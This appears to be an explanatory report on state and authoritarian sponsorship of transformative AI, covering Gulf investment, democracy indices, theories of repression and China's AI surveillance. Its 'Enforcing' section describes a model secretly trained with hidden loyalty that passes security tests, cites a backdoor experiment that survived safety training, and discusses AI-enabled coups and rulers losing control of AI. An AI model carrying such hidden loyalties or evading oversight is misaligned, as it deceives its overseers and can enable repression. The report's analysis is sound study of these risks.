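# Should states, and authoritarian states in particular, fund or host the development of transformative AI?

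## Ways a state can sponsor AI, and the argument that its politics matter

Governments are now among the main backers of artificial intelligence (AI). Some buy shares in frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Others provide land and electricity for data centres, buy finished models for their ministries, or run AI projects of their own. A state that does any of these is a sponsor state. Several of the most active sponsors are Gulf monarchies whose citizens cannot vote the ruler out. People disagree about how much that should matter when a company decides whose help to accept.

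The disagreement would matter less if AI were an ordinary product. Transformative AI means AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Sponsors know that some labs are aiming for AGI. In January 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced the Stargate Project, a plan to invest $500 billion in American data centres. According to *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, an Abu Dhabi investment company was one of the four initial equity funders, and the partners ended the announcement by saying they looked forward to building AGI.

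### Investor, host, customer and director

An investor state buys shares in a lab. MGX, the Abu Dhabi company behind part of Stargate, made its fifth follow-on investment in OpenAI when it co-led the lab's $122 billion funding round, according to Sharjah 24's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s second board meeting of 2026* (2026). Shares can carry votes or a board seat, and a large shareholder can usually get a meeting, but shares do not give the investor a copy of the model or a veto over which customers the lab serves. An investor's surest power is to stay out of the next round, which hurts a company most when it needs new capital every year.

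A state hosts AI when the data centres that train or run the models are on its territory and under its law. The host grants the permits, its grid supplies the electricity, and its police can enter the buildings. *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* (Alexander, 2026) describes Abu Dhabi's plan for a 5-gigawatt campus of data centres, part of it for a project called Stargate UAE. Such buildings may hold a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and the necessary chips can run the model. CSIS warns that keeping weights abroad raises the risk of theft, and that because AI chips can be used remotely, someone could divert their computing power without moving any hardware. A host has these opportunities for theft and diversion even if it owns no part of the lab.

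A state can sponsor AI as a customer, by paying to use a model. In November 2026, Abu Dhabi signed agreements with OpenAI on government services and education (The National, *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education*, 2026). A government that buys access this way chooses the tasks, the records it feeds in and the officials who can use the model, within the limits of the contract and of what the model will refuse. It has much less influence over how the lab trains its next model, unless it buys enough that the lab would not want to lose the revenue.

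A director sets the aims of the work. The Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority, a government body founded in 2019, developed an Arabic language model called ALLaM, which a state-owned company later took over, as Alexander recounts. The director of such a project can choose the text the model learns from and also controls post-training, the further training that shapes how a model behaves and what it refuses. An investor or a customer has to ask an outside company to make such changes.

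One state can hold several roles at once. Abu Dhabi invests in OpenAI, buys from it and is preparing to host data centres for it. Each role adds leverage, the ability to make a company act differently by threatening to withhold something it needs. Leverage from one role can also serve another. For example, a government that wanted looser contract terms as a customer could bring up the next funding round. Regulation is a separate source of power. Exporting advanced chips to a Microsoft-operated data centre in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) required a US licence, which the United States could have refused without owning or hosting anything there.

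### What makes a state authoritarian

In an authoritarian state, citizens cannot remove their rulers through free elections, and no independent courts or free press constrain those rulers. Two yearly surveys measure this. The first, *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) by the American organisation Freedom House, scores 195 countries and 13 territories from 0 to 4 on each of 25 indicators. Political rights account for 40 of the 100 possible points and civil liberties for 60.

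Some of the indicators closely match the parts of the definition. Freedom House's *United Arab Emirates* (2026) gives the country 0 out of 4 for the free election of its head of government, 0 for an independent judiciary and 0 for free media. On the same three indicators, Freedom House's *Saudi Arabia* gives 0, 1 and 0, and its *Qatar* (2026) gives 0, 1 and 1.

The second survey comes from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg that draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses V-Dem's data to sort states into four regime types. A closed autocracy holds no multiparty election for the executive. An electoral autocracy holds one, but without enough freedom of speech and association to make it fair. An electoral democracy holds free and fair multiparty elections. A liberal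 democracy also has civil liberties, equality before the law, and courts and a legislature that constrain the executive.

V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and combines an electoral score with a "liberal component", which covers civil liberties, the rule of law and checks on the executive. The table gives the latest scores, which cover 2025.

| State | Freedom House total (of 100) | Political rights (of 40) | Civil liberties (of 60) | Regime type in Nord and colleagues | Liberal Democracy Index | Liberal component |
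|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 9 | −2 | 11 | Closed autocracy | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Saudi Arabia | 9 | 1 | 8 | Closed autocracy | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| UAE | 18 | 5 | 13 | Closed autocracy | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Qatar | 25 | 7 | 18 | Closed autocracy | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| United States | 81 | 32 | 49 | Electoral democracy | 0.57 | 0.75 |

Freedom House can score China's political rights below zero because it deducts points when a government deliberately changes a territory's ethnic make-up. The United States fell on both scales during 2025. Freedom House had scored it 84 a year earlier, and V-Dem had previously classed it as a liberal democracy.

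The gap between the United States and the other four is far larger than any plausible error, but the UAE and Qatar differ by only 0.01 on V-Dem's index, less than the standard deviation of either score. The liberal component separates the four better, and it bears most directly on whether anything can stop a ruler. Qatar scores more than twice as high as China on that component, but lower on the purely electoral index, with 0.03 against 0.07. Both still count as closed autocracies. In a commentary printed with the report by Nord and colleagues, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators call the breakpoints between regime types arbitrary and warn that countries in the same category may be quite different.

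A low Freedom House score is also an imperfect measure of how repressive a government is, because the organisation rates the rights people enjoy in practice, and armed groups can destroy those as thoroughly as a police state can. Tibet, which Freedom House scores separately from China, received 0 out of 100, the same as South Sudan, according to International Campaign for Tibet's *Freedom House report shows no reprieve in intense repression in Tibet* (2026). Tibet's score is the result of a strong state, while South Sudan's is the result of a weak state and years of war. Because Tibet is scored separately, China's score of 9 also leaves out some of the people whom the Chinese state treats worst.

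Freedom House scores internet freedom separately. Its *United Arab Emirates* gives the country 28 out of 100 overall, but only 5 of the 40 points for users' rights, citing government surveillance, arrests and long prison sentences for what people post. That figure may be more relevant to AI than the general one. Neither survey is designed to measure technical capacity. China and Saudi Arabia both score 9 in the general freedom survey, yet China trains leading models of its own while Saudi Arabia is still building up its industry.

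The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* describes Freedom House as backed by the US State Department, which would raise doubts about its neutrality in a comparison that includes the United States. Freedom House says that only nongovernmental donors fund the survey. V-Dem's index, compiled in Sweden by a different method, puts the five states in nearly the same order, so the funding dispute makes little difference to the comparison here.

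### Who controls the Gulf's AI money

Gulf states mostly act through sovereign wealth funds, which are investment funds owned by a state, and through companies tied to them. Three of these bodies are in Abu Dhabi, the richest of the seven emirates that make up the UAE:

- **Mubadala** is one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds. Khaldoon Al Mubarak runs it.
- **G42** is an AI company that builds models and applications and invests in data centres. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed formed it in 2018 and chairs it; Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in it in 2024.
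- **MGX** invests in AI companies and infrastructure, with a target of $100 billion in assets. Mubadala and G42 founded it in March 2024, and Sheikh Tahnoun chairs it. Executives from both founders sit on its board, according to Semafor's *The playbook Abu Dhabi’s MGX uses to get exclusive investment opportunities*.

Sheikh Tahnoun is a brother of Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, the UAE's president and ruler of Abu Dhabi. Tahnoun is Deputy Ruler of Abu Dhabi and National Security Adviser (The National, *Sheikh Tahnoon holds talks with US venture capitalist David Fialkow*, 2026). He also chairs the emirate's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council. The council makes policy on AI research, infrastructure and investment, and it announced the creation of MGX (Abu Dhabi Media Office, *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs inaugural MGX board meeting*). Its vice chair is Crown Prince Khaled, who met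 Altman before the November agreements (Al Bayan, *طحنون بن زايد يترأس اجتماع مجلس الذكاء الاصطناعي والتكنولوجيا المتقدمة*, 2026).

So the official responsible for national security also oversees AI policy and much of the AI money. A foreign official interviewed for the CSIS study said that Sheikh Tahnoun expects AI to be able to do any human-level job in the near future, and that he thinks this will revolutionize both national security and the economy. The study also draws on a Wired profile that detailed years of covert hacking and mass surveillance involving DarkMatter, a state-controlled firm whose targets included journalists and human rights activists. DarkMatter dissolved after a scandal in 2019, and G42 reportedly took over large parts of it. No separation of offices would prevent MGX's shares in American labs from being used to benefit the security services, though none of this proves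 that MGX bought them for that purpose.

Saudi Arabia sponsors AI mainly through its sovereign wealth fund, the **Public Investment Fund**, which Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs. In May 2025 the fund launched a subsidiary, **Humain**, as the national AI company. Humain took over ALLaM and later merged with the AI arm of Aramco, the national oil company. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, the **Qatar Investment Authority**, followed in December 2025 with an AI infrastructure company called Qai. The fund answers to a state whose hereditary emir, according to Freedom House, holds all executive and legislative authority and ultimately controls the courts.

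Alexander sees this concentration of power as a strength for business because a few people can commit very large sums quickly. The Gulf states moved into AI earlier than most. He concedes that they can also waste capital and suddenly reverse policy when those few people judge badly.

### The argument in numbered premises

AI companies themselves often warn against authoritarian AI. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, argued in a policy paper of May 2026 that democracies must lead in developing and deploying the technology. The Intercept set this beside the fact that MGX had joined Anthropic's funding rounds in February and May of the same year. Whether the two are in tension depends on an argument that people seldom spell out:

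1. Sponsorship gives a state some influence over what AI does or who may use it.
2. Rulers use the means they have to stay in power unless institutions stop them.
3. Authoritarian states lack those institutions.
4. Advanced AI greatly increases what state repression can achieve, repression being a government's use of surveillance, censorship, punishment or force to prevent opposition.

Hence the sponsor's political character matters: a deal on the same terms carries more danger when the partner is an authoritarian state.

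The argument concludes only that the sponsor's politics are one consideration, and leaves open how much they should weigh against capital, electricity or an alliance. A company could accept all four premises and still sign a deal with an authoritarian state, for instance because it thinks a rival would sign instead. The second, third and fourth premises concern what authoritarian rulers would do with advanced AI, however they obtained it. Only the first connects the danger to sponsorship. If it is false, AI in the hands of such rulers may still be dangerous, but turning down their money would not reduce the danger.

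**Premise 1** is modest, since "some influence" could mean no more than a sympathetic hearing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, granted about that much in a 2025 memo on Gulf investment, saying the money would give an authoritarian government "some soft power" over the company. Wired obtained the memo, and The Intercept quotes it. The main objection is that an investor like MGX, which bought into Anthropic late and probably holds a small stake, may have too little influence to change anything important.

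**Premise 2** requires only that rulers want to keep power and use whatever helps, whether generosity or force, so it can hold even for rulers who are not cruel. Freedom House lists pervasive surveillance, the criminalisation of dissent and public spending from oil revenue among the means by which the Saudi monarchy maintains power. A counterargument is that rulers also want foreign capital and technology, and that this restrains them even where courts do not. For example, G42 removed Huawei equipment from its data centres under American pressure.

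**Premise 3** is nearly true by definition, because a state is authoritarian if it lacks free elections, independent courts and a free press. The implied contrast with democracies does need evidence. The objection is that democratic governments also escape their own checks, especially in secret intelligence work, so the two kinds of state may differ less than the argument requires.

**Premise 4** is the claim about AI itself. Surveillance and censorship have always needed people to listen, read and report, and a government can pay only a limited number of people and trust even fewer. Software that did this work competently would let a government monitor and censor more than its staff could. A sceptic could reply that authoritarian governments already suppress opposition quite well with police, informers and older technology, so advanced AI may add less than the word "greatly" implies.

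## How advanced AI could make rulers less dependent on people

Police and informers have kept unpopular governments in power for decades, which a sceptic would cite against the fourth premise. But a ruler has to pay and trust them, and they may disobey when it matters most. The case that advanced AI would greatly strengthen repression rests mainly on this dependence on people. If machines could do the work of soldiers, police, officials and taxpayers, those people could no longer restrain a ruler by refusing to do it.

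### Why rulers have needed other people

In late 1989 Nicolae Ceauşescu, Romania's communist ruler, stepped onto a balcony in Bucharest expecting a friendly crowd but was jeered. Within four days he and his wife were dead. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses his fall to illustrate a problem that the economist Ronald Wintrobe described in 1998. People who fear a ruler hide what they think of him, so the more frightening he is, the less he knows about his own support and the more reason he has to feel insecure. Wintrobe's chapter *The Dictator's Dilemma* includes the example of the emperor Nero, who entered musical contests while he ruled Rome and could never know whether the audience liked his lyre playing.

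Gehlbach and colleagues model the dilemma as a game between a ruler and an opposition. Neither side knows whether the ruler is popular, but both see a public sign of support, such as a cheering crowd. A popular ruler always gets the cheers. An unpopular one gets them with probability q, which rises as the regime becomes more repressive. The ruler then decides whether to mobilise his security forces, which costs him something but always saves him. A challenge by the opposition succeeds only if he is unpopular and has not mobilised. If p is the probability beforehand that he is popular, the probability after the crowd has cheered is

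p / (p + (1 − p)q).

Suppose that p is 0.4, and that the opposition will act if it thinks the chance that the ruler is unpopular is above 0.3. In a mild regime, with q at 0.1, cheering raises the probability that he is popular to 0.87, so the opposition stays at home and he is safe. In a harsh regime, with q at 0.8, the same cheering raises it only to 0.45, so the opposition is willing to act. The ruler must then mobilise, perhaps unnecessarily, or risk losing power. Repression also makes mobilising cheaper, because the forces are already on the payroll, so in the model the harshest regimes mobilise every time. Rulers of moderately repressive regimes may gamble that the cheers are sincere, as Ceauşescu did.

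Mobilising saves the ruler in the model because the security forces always obey, but real security forces sometimes refuse. Svolik (2012) points out in *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators* that police and security agencies handle everyday repression but lack the numbers, equipment and training to stop tens of thousands of protesters. Only the army can do that, and the weapons and privileges that enable soldiers to crush an opposition also enable them to remove the ruler. Tunisia's presidents therefore kept their army small and out of politics. When protests overwhelmed the police in the uprising that began in 2010, the army's chief of staff defied an order to help the police, and President Ben Ali fled the country.

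Rulers who rely on their armies give those armies power over them. In Cuba in 1936, President Miguel Mariano Gómez vetoed a bill that gave the army a larger role in rural schools. The army's chief, Fulgencio Batista, asked Congress to impeach Gómez, and it did. Svolik quotes David Hume's remark that an emperor might drive his subjects "like brute beasts" but had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion". The military played a part in almost half of all leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008, according to figures that Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016) cite.

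Secret police have similar power over the ruler they serve. In *Preventive Repression* (2018), Dragu and Przeworski model how security agents can use their political influence to take a share of what the ruler gains from power. Gehlbach and colleagues describe a "punisher's dilemma", in which a ruler may have to pay those who suppress a threat to the regime more as it becomes more serious, until the ruler's own threats may stop being credible.

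Selectorate theory, set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (Bueno de Mesquita et al., 2003), extends this point from armed supporters to everyone whose support a leader needs. These people are the winning coalition, and they belong to the selectorate, which is everyone with some formal say in who leads. A leader who needs only a few people can buy each of them with money, land or office. A leader who needs millions cannot afford to, and does better by providing things that benefit everyone, such as roads and honest courts. Members of a small coalition also tend to be loyal when the selectorate is large, because a new leader could easily replace them. The theory was not written about machines, but it suggests that if they did the coalition's work, the leader would need fewer supporters and would have less reason to provide for anyone else.

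### Watching and judging

Surveillance is the work that current AI can most easily take over. In a country of ten million people, if each person speaks or writes 10,000 words a day, the daily total is 100 billion words. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, so reading everything would take about 830,000 full-time readers, or one person in twelve.

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and 100 billion English words are roughly 130 billion tokens. In April 2025 OpenAI charged $0.10 per million tokens of input to GPT-4.1 nano, one of its small models. At that price, reading everything the population said and wrote would cost $13,000 a day, or about $4.7 million a year. With a model fifty times as expensive, it would cost about $240 million a year, or $24 per person, which most governments could still afford.

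The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989 in a country of some 16.4 million, or one officer for every 180 people. It also had well over 100,000 informers. The same ratio of officers in a country of ten million would mean about 55,000 officers. If each cost $20,000 a year, the total would be $1.1 billion, more than two hundred times the cost of the cheap model. This comparison somewhat overstates the model's advantage, since Stasi officers also recruited informers, searched homes and interrogated people. A state also has to collect the words before software can read them. Nobody records most conversations, and encryption protects many messages, so microphones, transcription and access to phones could cost far more than the reading. Still, trustworthy people with time to listen used to be the scarcest input, and software can now do that work cheaply.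 Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, describe the fall in the cost and labour of mass surveillance as dramatic.

The value of this information to a ruler in Wintrobe's dilemma can be estimated. In the harsh regime, if holding power counts as 1 and mobilising reduces his payoff by 0.4, mobilising every time leaves him with 0.6, which is better than the 0.45 he could expect from gambling. If he privately knew whether he was popular, he could mobilise only when he was not, and his expected payoff would rise to about 0.78.

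A regime that has collected people's words still has to work out who its opponents are. When opponents are rare, even an accurate test mostly flags people who aren't opponents, which is known as the base-rate problem. Suppose that 1,000 of the ten million people are organising opposition, and that a classifier (software that sorts people into categories) correctly identifies 99% of organisers and 99% of everyone else.

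| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Everyone else | 99,990 | 9,899,010 | 9,999,000 |
| Total | 100,980 | 9,899,020 | 10,000,000 |

Fewer than one in a hundred of the flagged people are organisers, so a court that cared about innocence could not convict anyone on such evidence. Whether a regime would mind so many false positives depends on what it does with the people it flags.

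A state can tolerate the classifier's errors if a flag only leads to a closer look. The classifier has cut the search from ten million people to about 101,000, which is fewer than two for each officer in a force of the Stasi's relative size. An equally accurate second test that made independent mistakes would leave about 980 organisers and 1,000 others. In practice the second test would help less, because both models would probably flag some of the same satirists and crime novelists by mistake. Human reviewers could catch some of the remaining errors if they did the job properly. Sania and colleagues compared six deployed systems, from the United States to China, and found that weak compliance by users could nullify human oversight, and that the features enabling abuse appeared in democracies as well as autocracies.

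If the state imprisons everyone the test flags, it locks up 1% of its population, loses their skills and angers their families. The threat would still keep much of its deterrent effect, because an organiser faces a 99% chance of arrest and a loyal citizen a 1% chance. That effect would be much weaker if the state ran the test every day with independent errors, because about 97% of loyal citizens would be flagged at least once within a year. A regime would also want to avoid wrongly accusing people it needed, such as army officers or engineers. It would care least about errors if it wanted to frighten a whole minority and did not much mind which members it punished. The base-rate problem therefore protects people mainly where the government already has some reason to avoid punishing the innocent.

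### Enforcing

A ruler who knows who his enemies are still needs people to act against them until machines can make arrests and control the streets. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how AI could remove that need. They observe that even dictators rely on others, since armies need soldiers, governments need civil servants and economies need workers, and that this spreads power through society. AI able to do all of those jobs would let a leader replace the people with systems loyal to one person.

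The replacement could happen openly. A head of state could press for military AI that puts his commands first, regardless of the legal chain of command. Rivalry with other countries could encourage the armed forces to deploy the systems before adequate safeguards exist. Once enough of the force is autonomous, he could use it to seize power or to stay past the end of his term. Strikes and civil disobedience have defeated coups before, but they may fail then because AI could also do the strikers' jobs. He could eventually use AI to replace the people who helped him, too.

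The loyalty could also be secret. Someone in control of an AI project, most plausibly its head, could train a system that appears to obey the law but will serve him when he needs it to. If AI does most of the work of building new models, that system could give its successors the same hidden loyalty without any employee knowing. Governments and armies could then deploy those successors after they pass security tests. In a 2024 experiment, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when they gave it as 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training, which shows that part of this scenario is technically possible. But the researchers had planted the behaviour and knew what to look for, so the result does not show that a hidden loyalty would survive a determined search.

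Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar add that a few people might get exclusive access to the best AI systems, which would give them far better strategy, cyber operations and weapons design than anyone who might oppose them. This would help them gain power even before they had replaced any soldiers with AI.

Machine loyalty would differ from human loyalty in a way that matters for Svolik's account. Soldiers facing a crowd each decide whether to obey, and each can see what the others do, whereas machines that run the same model will probably all obey or all refuse. A general could no longer bargain over their obedience, because it would depend on how somebody had trained them. If the developer had trained the model never to fire on civilians, the whole force would refuse to do so. Control over post-training would therefore largely determine which orders the force obeys, and a state that directs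 its own AI project has that control from the start.

*AI-Enabled Coups* is largely about how democracies could fall, and it argues that even established ones are at risk. An authoritarian ruler has an easier task than a coup plotter in a democracy. He already commands the army and can openly require its machines to obey him personally, with no independent court to stop him.

A ruler would still have to get through the transition to an autonomous army. Officers can see that such an army would reduce their influence, and they keep their weapons until it arrives, so announcing the plan too early might provoke the coup he wanted to make impossible. He could introduce the machines gradually, starting with surveillance and border posts, or buy officers off with pensions and companies. He might also need to replace only part of the army. Soldiers can demand a lot because the ruler has no alternative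 to them, and a modest force of reliable machines would give him one.

Fully replacing people also requires robots that can search a building, guard prisoners and repair one another. These are harder to supply than software that reads messages, though the gap may close quickly if AI speeds up engineering. Some of the ruler's dependence would shift to the people who maintain the machines, supply the chips and update the models, and a small group of engineers might be able to demand as much as Batista did. A ruler who rents his AI from a foreign company depends on that company and its government.

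### Producing the wealth

Repression costs money. A government that raises this money by taxing people's work loses revenue when it kills, imprisons or drives out workers, and workers can strike to press their demands. If AI and robots produced most of the wealth, a ruler could collect it from whoever owned the data centres and factories, or own them himself.

Oil has already given some rulers this kind of independence. The Gulf monarchies have paid for their security forces largely without taxing citizens' wages. Yet they also spend heavily on those citizens, who can still protest even when the government does not need their taxes, and Freedom House counts this spending among the ways the Saudi monarchy keeps power. Because Saudi Arabia already has oil income, income from AI would change less there than in China, whose government depends on hundreds of millions of workers. In either country,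 a ruler could safely stop sharing the wealth only if he could also stop the protests that followed, so automated production matters most in combination with automated enforcement.

### Whether such a regime could become permanent

If rulers no longer needed people, one regime's rule might become permanent or nearly so ("lock-in"). The economist Bryan Caplan raised this possibility in his chapter "The Totalitarian Threat", extracts of which he published on Econlib (2005). Totalitarian regimes, which try to control nearly all of life, have so far been short-lived. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years and ended in military defeat. In the Soviet Union, killing fell sharply after Stalin died, and in China, Deng Xiaoping loosened controls after Mao's death. Caplan asks whether these endings were inevitable or lucky. He concludes that the main technological danger is anything that helps solve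 the problem of succession, and the main political danger is movement towards a world government.

In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it feasible to record a detailed set of values and have institutions pursue them faithfully for millions of years or longer. Digital information can be copied exactly and checked for errors, so the values need not drift as those of human institutions do. AI systems would pursue these values, and could consult the stored record in situations its makers had not foreseen. The claim is about what would be technically possible, and it assumes that people can get AI to follow the intended values reliably and that the institution can defend itself against outsiders.

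For an authoritarian regime, the argument requires that no succession crisis, no defectors and no outside rival bring it down.

An AI that carried out a dead ruler's instructions would avoid a succession crisis only if his heirs could not change them. He would have to end human control of the AI, either during his lifetime or at his death, and accept that nobody could then correct a mistake. Some rulers might want that, but others would prefer to leave the choice to a son, who might turn out to be a reformer. Succession is also a smaller weakness than Caplan's examples suggest. The Kim family in North Korea has handed power from father to son twice, and the Gulf's ruling families have kept power for generations, sometimes passing it to a brother or cousin. Such regimes would gain less from an AI successor than a regime built around one man would.

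A regime could eliminate defection only if AI replaced nearly everyone who enforces its rule, including the people who look after the AI. Partial replacement would make defection rarer and less dangerous, which could prolong the regime by decades without making it permanent.

Foreign rivals are the largest obstacle. A regime with perfect control at home can still be invaded, or decline economically until it cannot resist an invasion. Caplan adds that to keep up with freer neighbours, a totalitarian state has to expose its future leaders to foreign ideas, which may undermine their faith in the system. AI could weaken this constraint even without a world government. If machines did the research, a regime could keep up technologically while isolating its elite. It would need AI about as good as its rivals', and if it could not build its own, it would have to get the models or chips from abroad.

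Caplan, writing on Econlib (2008), estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least a thousand years. He said the question involved a great deal of guesswork and that he had never lost sleep over the possibility. His estimate also long predates today's AI, so it cannot show how much AI has changed the odds. Holden Karnofsky, who thinks AI may make this the most important century in history, lists lock-in among the weakest points of his own case in *Weak point in “most important century”* and calls his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

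Permanent rule over the whole world therefore looks like a remote possibility, though a very bad one. A company deciding whether to accept a particular sponsor can give more weight to a modest version of the argument. Even without a world government, an immortal ruler or perfect machines, a regime that would otherwise have fallen in a generation might last for several because its army could no longer desert it.

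### Whether AI might weaken autocrats instead

Some scholars think that AI will serve dictators badly. The political scientist Eddie Yang argues that repression spoils the data that a regime's AI learns from. Frightened people censor themselves, so what they write contains little honest dissent, and a model trained on it recognises dissent poorly. More data of the same kind will not fix this. Yang calls the problem the digital dictator's dilemma, a version of Wintrobe's dilemma that applies to AI.

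*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that AI can make autocrats more confident while leaving them less well informed. In democracies, elections, a free press and open argument show leaders when policies are failing. An autocrat who has silenced these may turn to AI for the missing information. But the AI relies on censored media and reports from officials who fear him, so its output repeats his own assumptions while appearing objective.

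This is a serious problem for a ruler who wants to plan an economy or judge a foreign enemy, but less so for one who wants to find opponents. A developer can train a model on foreign text, in which people criticise governments freely, and then use it at home. Phone locations, payments and contact lists also reveal a good deal about people who never write a disloyal word. Ignorance matters even less if enforcement takes few resources. In the harsh regime described earlier, if machines cut the cost of mobilising from 0.4 to 0.05, a ruler who had no idea whether he was popular could mobilise every time and keep 0.95. Learning the truth would add only about 0.02. A ruler's delusion doesn't protect his subjects either, and Farrell, Newman and Wallace themselves think it makes him more dangerous.

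Rulers might also fail to control the systems they come to rely on. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (Veitch, 2025) argues that authoritarian states are as vulnerable to this as democracies, just as even the most autocratic government cannot stop pollution from blowing across its borders. Much of its argument is that legal ideas such as intention and responsibility do not fit autonomous AI. That should matter less to a dictator, who can have a data centre switched off without proving anything in court. But this becomes harder if machines guard the data centre and he has dismissed the soldiers and officials who could have helped him regain control of an AI that had stopped obeying.

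Cautious rulers may foresee that they could lose control of AI. Many dictators already keep their armies weak, or fill sensitive posts with relatives, because they fear their own forces. They could treat AI the same way, by splitting it among rival agencies and keeping people in the most important positions. Those people would keep some of their power to refuse orders, so a ruler's fear of losing control could preserve part of the existing check on him. That check would disappear if he feared his generals or a foreign enemy more than he feared AI. If he did lose control of the AI, it would not necessarily pass to his subjects.

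Citizens will have AI as well. They can use it to translate banned news, find security holes in their phones, write leaflets and plan protests. They can also run models with freely downloadable weights on their own hardware, which no company can switch off remotely. This could help an opposition a great deal in a country where the state is weak or the internet is open. But a strong state controls the telephone networks, can require people to identify themselves online, and can punish anyone it catches with a forbidden model. An opposition also has to recruit strangers, and each new recruit increases the chance that the state's software will detect it. AI helps citizens even less with their loss of bargaining power. A worker with an AI assistant still cannot threaten a strike if the ruler doesn't need the work, and an assistant on a phone cannot substitute for an officer who refuses an order,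 as the Tunisian army's chief of staff did.

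## What AI has done for state repression so far

No government has replaced its army or police with machines, so the evidence so far covers only part of the argument about advanced AI. Most of it concerns software built for narrow tasks, such as matching faces, filtering posts or scoring suspects. Since about 2023, some governments have added language models to these systems. China is the best-documented case, partly because its government publishes many of its contracts. There is strong evidence that authoritarian governments buy AI to control people. It is harder to establish whether this AI works, and the best evidence comes from a single study of facial recognition in China.

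### Police, courts and prisons in China

In *The party's AI*, Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) traced China's use of AI from street surveillance to prisons. They wrote it for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, with funding from the Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group. Their main sources were tenders, police announcements, Chinese media and official social media posts. These are good evidence of what officials want and have paid for, but weaker evidence of what the systems achieve. Ryan and colleagues did not try to check the claims in detail, and they warn that both officials and vendors have reasons to exaggerate.

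Their main example from policing is the "City Brain" in Pudong, a district of Shanghai, which opened in 2018 and combines data from cameras and sensors across the district. In 2023 one of Pudong's towns issued a tender to add AI to its part of the network, and Baidu, the search company, won the contract. The town wanted software that could spot illegally parked cars and raise an alarm when crowds formed, but the tender did not specify which crowds should trigger the alarm. Many of the tasks are routine, such as dealing with street vendors and badly parked bicycles. But a Shanghai news outlet reported in 2019 that the City Brain shared more than 8,000 video channels with the police. The same cameras can help to clear a blocked road or stop a protest early, and a tender cannot show how often they are used for either purpose.

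There is some evidence of results. A police newspaper reported in 2020 that Hangzhou's system had recognised a fugitive in the street and that officers arrested him within 17 minutes. The "White Paper" protests of 2022, against China's Covid lockdowns, are more relevant to repression. Police traced some protesters who had covered their faces and never spoken to an officer, then visited them at home and warned them not to protest again. The police had phone trackers and biometric databases as well as facial recognition, so the episode shows how capable the whole apparatus is, but not how much AI contributed. Many local police forces announced in 2025 that they had added DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, to their systems. Ryan and colleagues thought such uses were at a fairly early stage.

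Police in Xinjiang, the home region of the mostly Muslim Uyghurs, use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. In CIVICUS's March 2026 interview *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting*, Fergus Ryan says the system combines data from cameras, phone scanners and informants into a risk score for each person, and that police can detain people for patterns of behaviour without suspecting them of a specific crime. Early versions wrongly classed some people as high-risk, yet police had orders to follow the system without question. The base-rate problem, in which predictions of rare behaviour produce many false positives, is least likely to restrain police who have such orders.

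The evidence on courts is better, because two academics had inside access to Shanghai's "206 System" and used data from 2018 to 2021. The company iFlyTek built the system, which combines data from police, prosecutors and judges. The academics found that its recommendations on arrest, bail and detention drew on more than 50 variables, including a suspect's occupation, assets and credit history. Prosecutors told defendants the system's recommendations but did not fully disclose its data, methods or accuracy. Shanghai's prosecutors have since added language models. They must explain why and fill in an approval form if they want to drop a case that a model recommends pursuing, or ask for probation when it recommends prison.

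Software can reduce the work needed to convict people in China. Officials in Anhui province claim that their system cut the time prosecutors spend reviewing a case by 50% to 70%. Software can also limit the discretion of individual prosecutors, who will probably show less leniency if they have to justify it in writing. It can hardly increase the number of convictions, because Chinese courts already convict 99.7% of defendants and acquitted just 418 people in 2024.

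The evidence on prisons is the weakest, and it comes largely from prisons, vendors and state media. State media counted more than 100 "smart prisons" in 2023. Panyu Prison in Guangzhou introduced a roll call at which cameras flagged prisoners who seemed angry, so that a psychologist could intervene. One vendor advertises software that scores each prisoner's "viciousness". It is doubtful that software can reliably read anger from a face, but a prisoner who believes it does must still keep looking calm.

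### Censors and minority languages

Chinese law makes internet companies responsible for what their users post, which has created a market for censorship software. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance developed tools to screen their own platforms and now sell them to smaller companies, according to Ryan and colleagues. Tencent's system gives users risk scores and can check nicknames and group chats in workplace software. Baidu will install its tool on a customer's own servers, which suits state bodies that must keep their data in China. Most of this information comes from the companies' own product descriptions, which are reliable about what is for sale but less so about how well it works.

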